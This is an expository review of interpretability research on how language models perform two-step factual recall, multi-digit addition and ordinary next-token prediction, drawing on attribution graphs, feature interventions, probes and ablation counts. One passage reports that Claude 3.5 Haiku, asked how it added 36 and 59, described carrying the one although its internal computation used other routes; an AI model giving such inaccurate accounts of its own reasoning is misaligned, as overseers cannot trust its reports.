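Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model released in October 2024, using a transcoder with 30 million features. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model puts 98 percent of its probability on "Austin". The researchers sorted the features by hand into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital", and found these routes:

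- The "Dallas" features, with some help from the "state" features, activate the "Texas" features.
- The "capital" features activate the "say a capital" features, which promote the names of capitals in general.
- The "Texas" and "say a capital" features together promote "Austin", partly directly and partly through "say Austin" features.
- The "Dallas" features also feed the "say Austin" features directly, without going through "Texas".

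Only the first step has no counterpart in one-step recall. Once the "Texas" features are active, Texas is the subject, as the Colosseum was, and "capital" is the relation. Both then support the same answer.

This graph describes the rewritten model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing features in the original model. They inhibited one group of features at a time by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal activation. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" and "say Austin" features but hardly affected "say a capital". The most likely answers were then other state capitals, with "Albany" at 34 percent probability and "Sacramento" at 33 percent. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. Without the "say a capital" features, the model stopped answering with capitals.

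A swap tests the middle step more directly. The researchers ran similar prompts about other places, such as the state containing Oakland, and saved the features for the place in the middle. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, set the "Texas" features to −2 times their normal values and activated the saved ones. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports five swaps:

| Replacement for Texas | Source prompt | Strength of the new features | Top answer |
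|---|---|---|---|
| California | Oakland | 2× | Sacramento, 97% |
| Georgia | Savannah | 2× | Atlanta, 78% |
| British Columbia | Vancouver | 8× | Victoria, 92% |
| China | Shanghai | 8× | Beijing, 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | Thessaloniki | 8× | Constantinople, 93% |

Since the word "Dallas" stayed in the prompt throughout, later parts of the model must be using the intermediate features. They must also use them in a general way, because features from a prompt about an ancient empire lead to that empire's capital. The three places that aren't US states needed a much stronger intervention, which suggests that they fit less well into the model's computation on this prompt.

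The swaps are weaker evidence of how much of "Austin" normally comes from the direct route. Suppose a "say Austin" feature gets 3 from "Texas" and 1 from "Dallas", and is active at any input above zero. If the "Texas" features are set to zero, the feature still gets 1 and stays active. If they are set to −2 times their normal value, the feature's input is −6 + 1 = −5, and it becomes inactive. The "say Austin" features became inactive in four of the five swaps, but by Ahmad and colleagues' reasoning about doses, this intervention is too strong to show that the direct route would have failed by itself.

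Hanna and colleagues reproduced the result in Gemma-2 2B. They set its "Texas" features to −4 times their normal values and its "California" features to 10 times theirs. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44 to 9 percent, and "Sacramento" became the most likely output at 30 percent. The remaining 9 percent for "Austin" may have come through the direct route, through "Texas" features that the transcoder missed, or both.

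*Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compared the features for the Dallas and Oakland prompts. Early-layer features, at layer 6.3 on average, carried over from one city to the other 64 percent of the time. Features that promote a particular answer were more specialised and came later, at layer 16.4 on average. These results are consistent with the model using a shared path for the question and a separate path for each place.

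Lindsey and colleagues describe all their examples, including the Dallas prompt, as success cases. This one therefore shows that a model can take the intermediate step, but not how often models do so.

### How often models take the intermediate step

Models often answer two questions correctly but fail on the question that combines them, a pattern called the compositionality gap. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters on 20 chains of two facts each. Together the models answered 119 of 120 single questions correctly, but only 35 of 60 combined ones. A typical mistake was to stop at the intermediate answer, such as giving "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. This is what one would expect if the second step failed.

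The gap also exists in Llama 3 8B, a somewhat larger model. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, looked at questions for which the model got each individual fact right. It still failed 41 percent of the questions that combine two facts and 59 percent of those that combine three or four.

A correct answer doesn't prove that the model took the intermediate step. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested for each step separately, using prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". For the first step, they tested whether "the singer of 'Superstition'" makes the model recall Stevie Wonder internally more than a description of someone else does. For the second, they tested whether strengthening this recall makes the model use what it has stored about his mother. They found strong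 evidence for the first step, but only moderate evidence for the second and for the two together. Only the first step became more common in larger models. For some types of relation, though, models used both steps on more than 80 percent of prompts.

One reason the second step fails may be that the model works out the intermediate answer only after the early layer where the second fact is stored. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment by Biran and colleagues (2024), who copied a later layer's state back into an earlier layer and ran the model on from there. This improved the answers, as we would expect if some intermediate answers come too late for earlier layers to use.

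A model can also skip the intermediate step. If the subject and the final answer often appear in the same text, as "Dallas" and "Austin" surely do, it can learn the link between them directly. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore left out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. One of their examples asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. Someone could guess "United States" from her name without finding the year.

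Using invented facts rules out such links. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models couldn't combine two of these facts, but could sometimes combine one with a real fact. Those successes are hard to explain without an intermediate step, though the failures show that storing both facts isn't enough. How a model learned the facts may also matter.

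More recent models do better on real facts. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asked models questions such as which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death, without letting them write out any reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 percent of the two-step questions and 34 percent of the three-step ones, compared with 31 and 7 percent for Claude Opus 4. Accuracy alone can't identify the mechanism, but the models are unlikely to have memorised a direct association between an inventor's age and a chemical element.

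*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) found both mechanisms by decoding the residual stream. The intermediate answer was detectable before the final one in some cases but not in others. The direct mechanism was more common when the step from subject to answer resembled a fixed shift in the embedding space. For instance, if roughly the same vector led from "Dallas" to "Austin" and from "Oakland" to "Sacramento", the model could reach the capital without representing the state. Failing to decode an intermediate answer is weaker evidence than decoding one, because the model may represent it in a form that the method misses.

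### When the answer appears before the step it depends on

If each step depends on the one before it, the intermediate answer should appear in an earlier layer than the final one. Liu and colleagues tested this in GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on questions with up to four steps. They used Patchscopes, which copies the state at one token and layer into a placeholder in a second prompt. This second prompt leads the model to describe what the placeholder stands for. If the description of a state from the Dallas prompt mentions Texas, the researcher counts "Texas" as decodable at that layer.

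This table gives the average earliest layer at which the first intermediate answer could be decoded at the subject's last token, and the same for the final answer at the prompt's last token. It covers only questions that the model answered correctly and for which it also got every underlying single fact right.

| Steps | GPT-J: first intermediate | GPT-J: final answer | Llama 3 8B: first intermediate | Llama 3 8B: final answer |
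|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 | 8.4 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 5.4 | 9.5 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

With two steps, the intermediate answer appears before the final one, as a chain predicts. With three, the final answer appears after the first intermediate answer but before the second in both models. With four, Llama's final answer appears before any intermediate one. Liu and colleagues call this early appearance of the final answer layer-order inversion and report that it becomes more common as the number of steps grows.

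They propose that early layers recall many related facts at once, including possible final answers, and that attention in later layers picks out the relevant one. This resembles the additive account of one-step recall. But an answer can be decodable without the model using it. Descriptions generated from early layers are also noisy, so Liu and colleagues also filtered their results. The four-step row for GPT-J is based on only 42 questions.

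They also tested which activations the models use, by patching in single activations from a run with a corrupted subject. In GPT-J, replacing early activations near the end of the prompt lowered the probability of the right answer more than replacing those at the subject, especially on longer questions. In Llama 3 8B, replacing early activations near the end had much less effect than replacing those at the subject. The early guess therefore seems to matter in GPT-J, the weaker model, while Llama's answer still depends mostly on what happens at the subject.

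### The three tests for each kind of recall

In one-step recall, the steps along the subject route must happen in order. A subject head can raise the score of "Italy" only if earlier MLP layers have written information about Italy at "Colosseum". Relation heads don't need that lookup, so the two routes run largely in parallel.

Because the relation heads act independently, the subject's and the relation's contributions plausibly add together in one-step recall. Testing this would require removing the subject's contributions, then the relation's, then both, and comparing how much the logits fall each time. Some redundancy is likely because several heads and MLP layers support the same answers, and the Hydra effect in Chinchilla 7B also appeared in factual recall.

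Two-step recall passes the test of order on the Dallas prompt, because the "Texas" features depend on "Dallas" and changing them changes the capital the model names. The test should fail when a model goes straight from the subject to the answer. Results for longer questions suggest that the order becomes less strict as steps are added.

The published interventions don't show whether two-step recall is additive. Removing either "Dallas" or "say a capital" eliminates "Austin", as would happen in a circuit that needs both inputs. But the invented table for the Colosseum is a sum, and "Italy" also loses to another token if either the subject's or the relation's contributions are removed. Researchers can't distinguish a threshold from a sum using output probabilities, so here too they would have to compare the drops in logits.

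Redundancy in two-step recall depends on whether the model has a shortcut to the answer. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models still answered some questions after researchers removed the first fact in the chain, so those models must have had another way to reach the answer. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the direct edge from "Dallas" to "say Austin" could be such a shortcut. With an invented fact that never appeared beside the final answer in training, the model should have no shortcut and should fail to answer without the intermediate step.

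## Adding two numbers

Researchers who looked inside models have published three accounts of how a model gets from "36+59=" to "95" in a single pass. One is based on single neurons, one on groups of features, and one on the shape in which the model stores a number. The accounts overlap a great deal, although they sound incompatible at first. The researchers did not find models using the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the one. They also did not find models memorising sums the way they memorise capitals, though this would be possible in principle because there are only 10,000 ways to pair two numbers from 0 to 99.

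### Neurons that respond to simple patterns

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) covers all four basic operations in Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLP layers in the second half of the model produce the answer. This circuit alone accounted for 96 percent of the model's performance, measured by the logit of the right answer.

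In those MLP layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough to produce correct answers. Most of them respond to a simple pattern. On "226 − 68 =", for instance, one neuron responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the result leaves a certain remainder. Nikankin and colleagues call each pattern a heuristic and the collection a "bag of heuristics". The patterns cover 91 percent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation, but they defined the patterns themselves after looking at the neurons.

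Removing all the neurons of one type at a time lowered accuracy from 95 percent by an average of 29 points. Accuracy usually fell further on prompts that fit the pattern than on prompts that didn't. The model still got many answers right because several unrelated types of neuron support each answer.

Llama 3 8B's mistakes also suggest that the heuristic neurons' total contribution to the right answer's logit matters more than the number of neurons a prompt matches. Prompts the model got wrong matched more of these neurons on average than prompts it got right, but the neurons together added slightly less to that logit.

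### One route for size, another for the last digit

Ameisen and colleagues used an attribution graph to trace "36+59" through Claude 3.5 Haiku. One route estimates the size of the sum: features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. Another works out the last digit, because a "lookup table" feature for a 6 plus a 9 leads to features for sums ending in 5. (A third route, of medium precision, is left out below.)

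Suppose the size route adds 6 to the logit of every number from 88 to 97, and the last-digit route adds 6 to every number ending in 5. These values are invented:

| Candidate | Size route | Last-digit route | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 92 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 85 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 71 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The size route narrows the answer to a range that includes both 92 and 95, and the last-digit route narrows it to numbers ending in 5, such as 85 and 95. Only the sum of the two routes' outputs singles out 95. No step has to carry a one, because the size route's range includes 95 but not 85. This works as long as the range covers at most ten consecutive numbers, since a wider one could include two numbers ending in 5.

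Adding logits multiplies evidence, because the model exponentiates them:

e^(6 + 6) = e^6 × e^6

Each route makes the numbers it supports about 403 times as likely as those it doesn't. Together they make 95 about 403 × 403, or 163,000, times as likely as 71. This is why two routes that simply add can both be necessary. If the model chooses among the 199 possible sums from 0 to 198, removing routes has these effects:

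| Routes working | Lead of 95 over 71 | Probability of 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 12 | 93.4% |
| Size only | 6 | 9.6% |
| Last digit only | 6 | 4.9% |
| Neither | 0 | 0.5% |

In logits, the separate losses are 6 and 6 and the joint loss is 12, so the routes are additive. In probabilities, the separate losses are 84 and 89 percentage points and the joint loss is 93, which makes the routes look like a chain. In this example, a researcher who measured only accuracy or probability would wrongly conclude that one route depends on the other.

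The effect of removing the size route also depends on which rival answer 95 is compared with, as with "Italy" on the Colosseum prompt. Removing the route lowers 95's logit by 6 relative to 85's but does not lower it relative to 92's.

Experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku support the separation. Ameisen and colleagues inhibited groups of features by setting them to the negative of their normal values. Inhibiting the last digit of either number suppressed the rest of the last-digit route but left the size route mostly intact, and inhibiting the size features did the opposite. When they inhibited the features for the 6 in 36 + 59, the model confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, inhibiting the 9 in 59 should give 92, but the model answered 91, so the researchers warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

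The two real routes, unlike the invented ones, also meet before the output, at a feature for sums ending in 95, which then promotes the answer. Inhibiting this feature spread the model's predictions over a range of nearby numbers.

When asked how it got 95, Claude described the school method, including carrying the one. The graph for that longer prompt contained the same features as before and did not show this method. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add through a separate process.

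The same lookup feature is also active outside arithmetic exercises. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict the year 1995, apparently by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that the prediction changed to 1998 when the researchers replaced this feature with the one for a 9 plus a 9.

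### Numbers as angles

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent a number a as a vector close to a combination of a straight line and four circles. On a circle with period T, the number sits at an angle of 360° × a / T, so numbers that differ by T share a position. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole structure a helix because a line and a circle together trace one out.

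Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. For 36 + 59:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | Multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Ends in 95 |

The circle with period 100 is enough to identify 95 in principle, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it, so a little noise would make them hard to tell apart. The circles with shorter periods separate neighbours clearly but can't distinguish 95 from 85.

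To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, the researchers changed the first number in a prompt and then restored its original representation in different ways. Restoring the full vector at the best layer raised the right answer's logit by 8.34. Restoring only the fitted helix, which needs nine coordinates, raised it by 7.21. Restoring the nine coordinates that capture the most variation in the vectors raised it by 6.13, and restoring a polynomial fit raised it by 3.09.

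They describe a sequence of steps in GPT-J:

1. The model represents each number as a helix at its own token.
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move both helices to the last position.
3. MLP layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum.
4. MLP layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into logits.

MLP layers 14 to 18 affect the logits mostly through later components, while more of the later layers' effect is direct. This supports the order of steps 3 and 4. But Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the rotation. They suspect that the model uses identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, and they concede that their algorithm could be one of several that the model runs at once.

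### One computation at different scales

The neuron account and the helix account mostly describe the same thing. Both cover GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so any differences between the accounts can't be due only to the models. A neuron that reads the circle with period 2 can be active whenever the sum is even, and Nikankin and colleagues would classify it as a neuron for even results. A neuron that reads a long period, or the line, can be active over a range of sums. Ameisen and colleagues likewise compare their routes to high- and low-precision versions of the helix method.

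The helix doesn't cover everything. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for sums that start with certain digits, and circles describe those features poorly. The helix also did worse than the general-purpose fit when GPT-J had to divide by 5 or multiply by 1.5. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) suggests, based on a small exploratory analysis, that pattern neurons are parts of circuits for individual digits. A neuron for results from 200 to 290, for example, would belong to the circuit for the hundreds digit.

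The closest link between neurons and circles comes from *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), which studies how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions like "what month is six months after August?" The model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. The paper identifies 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP that do this addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. These neurons form clusters, each of which computes the sum for one period. Each cluster is a small set of similar neurons, as in the bag of heuristics, and handles one circle of the helix.

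This step happens in the layer 18 MLP. Just before it, Feucht and colleagues could swap in the starting month from another prompt and get the matching answer more than 95 percent of the time. Just after it, that success rate dropped by about 80 percentage points, while swapping in the result worked almost every time. When they moved the internal sum from a question about months into a plain addition prompt, the model output that sum, or the sum plus 100, in more than 60 percent of cases and never named a month.

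Researchers still disagree about how ordered the computation is. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered combination of heuristics, while in the helix account the model builds the sum first and reads it out afterwards. The two accounts are closer than they sound, because Nikankin and colleagues also found neurons that respond to only one of the two numbers and mainly supply information to later layers. The experiments on months support an intermediate sum, at least in Llama 3.1 8B.

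### A value can be readable without being used

An intermediate sum counts as a step only if later components use it. Reading it out of the model's activations isn't enough, as Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, show with a task whose steps can be written down exactly. Given a number N, a base B and a position D, the model must report one digit of N written in base B:

digit = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

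The brackets mean rounding down. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, the quotient is 15.94, which rounds down to 15, so the answer is 15. Three 10-layer transformers trained on this task got 99.83 percent of unseen combinations right.

The obvious way to evaluate the formula is to compute B^D, divide, round down, and take the remainder. At the token for D, linear probes (simple readouts trained on a model's activations) recovered B^D almost perfectly (R² = 1.00, where 1 is a perfect fit) and the quotient nearly as well (0.96). These results are weaker evidence for that sequence than they seem, because some of the values were almost as readable before training, when the models couldn't do the task.

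Darade and Thorat then replaced what the output positions read from the token for D with what those positions would have read there on another prompt. If the output positions read the quotient from that token, substituting from a prompt with N = 100 should change the answer from 15 to 6, because 100 / 16 is 6.25. In tests of this kind, substituting from a prompt with a different N or B never changed the answer, while substituting from one with a different D gave that prompt's answer 99.84 percent of the time. The output positions therefore take only D from that token, even though the quotient is readable there.

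N, B and D instead travel to the output positions along mostly separate routes and combine late. The models may still compute a quotient at the output positions, which Darade and Thorat didn't analyze in detail. Their result rules out one sequence of steps, the one the probes had made look likely.

Swapping a value is a better test than reading it, but it can also mislead. Suppose one direction in the stream tracks a property that the model never uses, and another changes the output but is unrelated to that property. A method that searches for a direction to swap can settle on one halfway between them. Swapping along it then changes the output as if the model used the property. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such false positives in two-digit addition and in grammar (*Parasite Features*, 2026).

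Feucht and colleagues used the same search method to locate the step at layer 18, but they also have other evidence. They trained probes only to read the sum in plain addition problems, and pushing activations along the probes' directions changed the model's answers about months. But they had to push with ten times the normal strength, so later layers probably use more than these directions.

To show that a model computes in ordered steps, researchers therefore need evidence that a later component responds specifically to the intermediate value. The Texas swaps in Claude 3.5 Haiku come close to providing that evidence, but the final answers that Liu and colleagues decoded from early layers do not.

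### The three tests for addition

Order matters within each route. A feature sums its inputs before applying a threshold, so it can't detect a total such as 5 directly from the two numbers. Ameisen and colleagues show that a feature active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would also have to be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because the same four contributions make up both pairs of sums. The model needs an intermediate step, which the lookup features provide. The steps in the size route can happen in almost any order relative to those in the last-digit route until the two routes meet.

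None of the three accounts tests whether the routes' effects on the logits add up. A proper test would remove the size route alone, the last-digit route alone, and both together, and each time measure the logit lead of 95 over each of 92, 85 and 71. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the drops from the two single removals would probably sum to more than the drop from removing both, because the feature for sums ending in 95 draws on both routes and removing either one would weaken it.

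The redundancy researchers find depends on what they remove. Many neurons support each answer, and the models often still answer correctly without a whole type of neuron. But in Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer, chosen because their patterns fit the prompt, reduced accuracy almost to zero. The two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku can't replace each other either, because a sum's approximate size doesn't determine its last digit.

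## How many components carry an ordinary prediction

Researchers chose the name, recall and addition tasks because each prompt has one clear answer. Most next-token predictions are less clear-cut. After the words "When everything is going well then you just", for example, one model's most likely next token is "have", at 33 percent. Oskin counted the components behind predictions like this one and got 8, 13, 53 or almost 24,000, depending on the question asked.

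The main model in that study has the same layout as GPT-2 small, and Oskin trained it on web text. A component is one MLP neuron or one channel of an attention head, and each head has 64 channels. The model has twelve layers, each with 3,072 neurons and 768 channels, for a total of 46,080 components. Oskin also tested twelve models from other groups, with up to 7 billion parameters. The study is a single-author preprint from September 2026, so its exact figures warrant more caution than the findings about the heads of the name circuit, which several groups have examined.

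### Three totals for the same sum

The counts use direct logit attribution, taken down to single neurons and channels. The contribution of each is

κ = a (c · u)

where a is how active it is, c is the fixed vector it writes, and u is the direction that raises the token, as before. The total leaves out the embeddings.

Oskin ranked the components and asked how many it takes to reach 90 percent of the total. The answer depends on what "total" means, because some contributions are negative. Suppose six components contribute 6, 5, 4, −2, −3 and −4 to the logit for "Rome", for a sum of 6.

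| Total | Value in the example | 90 percent of it | Components to reach it | Components in Oskin's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net (signs kept) | 6 | 5.4 | 1 | 53 |
| Positive contributions only | 15 | 13.5 | 3 | 11,974 |
| Absolute values | 24 | 21.6 | 5 | 23,971 |

The last column gives medians over 115 predictions in which the model's top token had a probability of at least 0.3. All three rows use the same contributions to the same predictions. The rows differ so much because the negative contributions typically add up to about 20 times the net. The 53 largest contributions add up to 90 percent of the net, and the thousands of smaller positive ones almost exactly cancel the negative ones.

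Oskin favours the net total, arguing that the cancelling contributions are overhead, a by-product of moving information between layers and keeping it organised. The supporting evidence is that a fixed linear map of the incoming stream accounts for about 74 percent of what a layer adds, whatever the model is about to predict. But this overhead also carries some predictive information, since the model still outputs the same token about a quarter of the time when such maps replace all the components at the final position.

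The net count can also be much smaller than the number of components that matter, because it is the size of the smallest group whose contributions match the total. In the small example, it includes only the component that adds 6, because the other five sum to zero. Yet removing the component that adds 5, with nothing else changed, would lower the logit from 6 to 1.

Changing the 90 percent threshold has little effect on the count, which falls by about a fifth at 80 percent and rises by about as much at 99 percent. The training run and the unit of counting matter more. Repeated training runs of the same design gave medians from 45 to 107, and counting whole heads instead of channels reduced the count from 53 to 24. Predictions the model is more confident about rest on fewer components. Among the twelve outside models, the net count ranges from 31 in OPT 125M to 330 in Mistral 7B, while the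 count by absolute values ranges from about 3,300 to 210,000.

Methods that trace several steps back from the output may need to divide by a total other than the net. Oskin cites Chen and colleagues, who found that dividing by the net at every step makes the ranking of components no better than chance, because the effect of a small divisor at one step compounds at the next. Ameisen and colleagues rank influence in their attribution graphs by absolute value, so their node counts aren't comparable with Oskin's 53.

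### Removing the largest contributors

To find which components a prediction requires, Oskin removed the largest contributors at the final position one at a time, keeping the earlier ones removed, until the model's top token changed. This took a median of 13 removals. Removing the same number of randomly chosen components changed at most about 5 percent of predictions.

The median of 13 excludes the 27 percent of predictions whose top token stayed the same even after Oskin had removed every component in the 90 percent set. In a separate test that removed the same number of components for every prediction, half the predictions had changed once that number reached 32. Medians for the outside models ranged from 6 to 34, and more of their predictions changed at some point.

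Removing more components sometimes brought the original token back. Oskin attributes this to the remaining components recomputing their outputs after each removal. There may also be a simpler cause. A component that supports the original token can support its closest rival even more, so removing that component can put the original token back ahead.

An earlier study that Oskin cites suggests the same conclusion. Arora and colleagues traced one prompt to 257 neurons, narrowed these down to 23 by hand, and found a single neuron that could change the model's top token.

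### Eight components that are enough

A component can be indispensable without being able to produce the answer, so Oskin also searched for sufficient sets. The search for one prediction works like this:

1. Start with the components whose removal changed the answer.
2. At the final position, set every other neuron and attention channel to zero. Let the kept components recompute their outputs from whatever is left in the stream.
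3. If the model doesn't output the original token, find the kept component whose contribution has fallen furthest below its normal level, and restore the components that supply its input. Repeat until the token returns.
4. Drop every member that the set can do without.

The search succeeded on 115 of 150 predictions, and the median set had 8 of the 46,080 components. Eight random components did not produce the token on any of the 115, and the eight largest contributors produced it on only 7 percent. On another 12 percent of the sampled predictions, the model gave the same token from the token's own embedding, with no components kept. Oskin excluded those predictions because they could not be attributed to any set of components.

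Eight components are far from enough to run the whole model. Every other position computes normally, so an attention channel in the set can read the results of any amount of processing done there. On the Colosseum prompt, hundreds of neurons could help look up "Italy" at the landmark's last token without adding to the count.

The search also checks each step against the token to be reproduced, so it shows that a small set of components exists but can't predict the token in advance. The search stops as soon as that token ranks first, so the set doesn't have to restore the token's original probability.

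It is unclear how much the result depends on using zeros. In a related search, Oskin replaced the removed components with the output of the fixed linear maps. The median set had 18 components, compared with 16 when the same search used zeros, and Oskin concludes that the result doesn't depend on zeroing. But Oskin reports elsewhere in the paper that the sufficiency measurements changed severalfold depending on whether zeros, averages or resampled values were used, and gives this as the reason for basing the paper's claims on the removal tests. It is therefore safest to treat the figure of 8 as a result about zeroing only.

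The sets were even smaller in some larger models, with a median of two components in Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. In Gemma-3 1B, a single component was enough for 49 of 134 predictions. Most of the single-component predictions Oskin examined more closely were punctuation marks and function words. The search failed more often in several of these models, and in Qwen2.5 7B it succeeded on only 32 of 60 predictions, so the medians may describe the easier predictions.

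### Small sets are not unique

Oskin then repeated the search from a random starting set. This search succeeded on 85 percent of predictions, compared with 89 percent for the first, and found sets of the same median size, six in this sample. But the two searches often found different sets. Their overlap was 0.31, measured as the number of shared members divided by the number of distinct members across both sets. (Two sets of six that share three members have an overlap of 3/9, or 0.33.) A fifth of the pairs shared no members.

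Finding a tiny sufficient set doesn't by itself support the circuit description, because an ensemble has such sets too. Suppose 20 components each add 0.3 to the lead of "Rome", for a total of 6. If a researcher zeroes 19 of them, "Rome" still leads by 0.3 and remains the top token. The ensemble therefore has 20 non-overlapping sufficient sets of one component each.

The failure of the eight largest contributors is better evidence for the circuit description. If each component added its usual amount whatever the others did, those eight should do well. They usually fail because zeroing the rest removes inputs that some of them depend on, so the order of the components matters. The search works by finding those inputs and putting them back.

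However, a typical neuron in a sufficient set gets only about a tenth of its input from other members, so the dependence doesn't run along one narrow chain. For the prediction "have", Oskin found a set of 18 components in which a layer 1 attention channel supplies 2 percent of the input to a layer 10 neuron, which supplies 13 percent of the input to a layer 11 neuron that promotes "have" above every other token.

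Oskin also started from each prediction's components and traced back through their main inputs, then the main inputs of those, until no new components appeared. The median prediction drew on 736 components, or 1.6 percent of the model. Removing all of them changed the prediction 98 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for a random set of the same size. In the outside models, the share ranged from 1.1 to 3.4 percent and didn't grow with model size.

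Additivity fails because removing the top contributors lowers the logit by only about half the amount they directly added. Separate sufficient sets show some redundancy, but one set might be a backup that doesn't contribute in the intact model. A researcher could check by removing one set from the intact model and measuring whether the other then contributes more. Two sets could also carry out much the same computation with different neurons, as Makou and colleagues found for circuits that copy tokens.

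Single components rarely pick out the exact token, which fits the ensemble description better than the sequential one. Oskin compared each contributing component's output with the direction that would best produce the token, on a scale where 1 is perfect alignment. A typical component scored 0.07, while the sum of the contributing components scored 0.45. Many components promote a grammatical group, such as first names or negated auxiliary verbs, and their combined output favors one member of that group.

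Researchers who looked for features rather than neurons found the same pattern. *Not Explaining GPT-2 Small Forward Passes* tried to explain five everyday predictions with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a small number of features. After "The biggest name in basketball is Michael", GPT-2 small gives "Jordan" a probability of 81 percent, but the feature with the largest estimated effect promoted various surnames that follow "Michael". The most influential feature matched the model's top token in only two of the five cases. Even in those two cases, the features feeding into it had no clear meaning, and the project counted this as a failure. Five prompts are too few to show how common the problem is, but they illustrate that finding the most influential part of a model doesn't necessarily explain the prediction.

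### What opposing contributions do

If the cancelling contributions are overhead, they shouldn't single out particular tokens. Oskin tested this with pairs of positions that end in the same four tokens but lead to different confident predictions. Suppose earlier text leads the model to predict "Italy" in one article and "Spain" in another. In the first article, the model might lower the score of "Spain", or it might leave that score alone and raise the score of "Italy" more.

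Across 100 pairs in each of six models, the evidence favoured the second possibility. The losing token kept between 48 and 73 percent of the support that its main contributors gave it where it won. Its total stayed positive in at least 95 percent of pairs, and the winner beat it by a median of three to five logits. Relative to its positive contributions, the loser's negative contributions were no larger than those of another candidate token. Removing the eight components that most opposed the loser made it the top token in only 8 to 26 percent of pairs, while removing eight that supported the winner changed the prediction in 30 to 72 percent.

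Oskin concludes that these models have no circuits that mean "not this token", which seems to contradict the work on copy suppression and counterweights, where later components oppose an answer in the intact model. One of Oskin's six models was GPT-2 small, which contains the copy-suppression head 10.7. The experiment measures something other than this kind of suppression, although Oskin presents it as a check for it.

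The experiment compares the opposition to the losing token with the opposition to other plausible tokens. A head that lowers all the leading candidates equally would show no difference, however strong its effect. The experiment also removes eight components at a time, while the effect of head 10.7 can be spread across its 64 channels. Copy suppression requires a competing token to have appeared earlier in the text, and only some of the competing tokens in ordinary text have. McDougall and colleagues instead examined the head on the tokens it suppresses. Ahmad and colleagues measured how opposition changes as an earlier signal weakens, which can't be determined from a total from one intact run.

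Both results can therefore be right. Some components oppose an answer in response to what earlier components wrote, but in the text Oskin studied, this opposition rarely decides which of two candidates wins. The outcome usually depends on how much support each candidate gets, and the model supports close runners-up almost as strongly as its answer. At the position where the winner came out ahead, the losing token's net contribution was 63 to 84 percent as large as the winner's.

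Some opposition isn't aimed at any particular token. Oskin cites work by Janiak and colleagues on a four-layer transformer in which later components removed about 90 percent of what one head had written to the stream. Such erasure fits the description of overhead, but the response of head 10.7 does not, because it depends on which token the model is about to predict. Leaving all negative contributions out of the net total ignores this difference. That is acceptable for identifying which components could carry the answer, but misleading for predicting the effect of removing one, since the opposition may shrink along with the component it responds to.

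### The part of a model that predicts from one token

A bigram model, like the direct path in the two-layer model, predicts the next token from the current token alone. It uses a table of how often one token follows another. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) searched for the part of a transformer that can make bigram predictions.

They trained a mask that keeps some of a model's weights and sets the others to zero. The training rewarded masks for reproducing the bigram probabilities and penalised them for keeping many weights. They left the token embeddings, unembeddings and normalisation unmasked. Each mask has to work for every token, whereas Oskin's sets differ from one prediction to the next.

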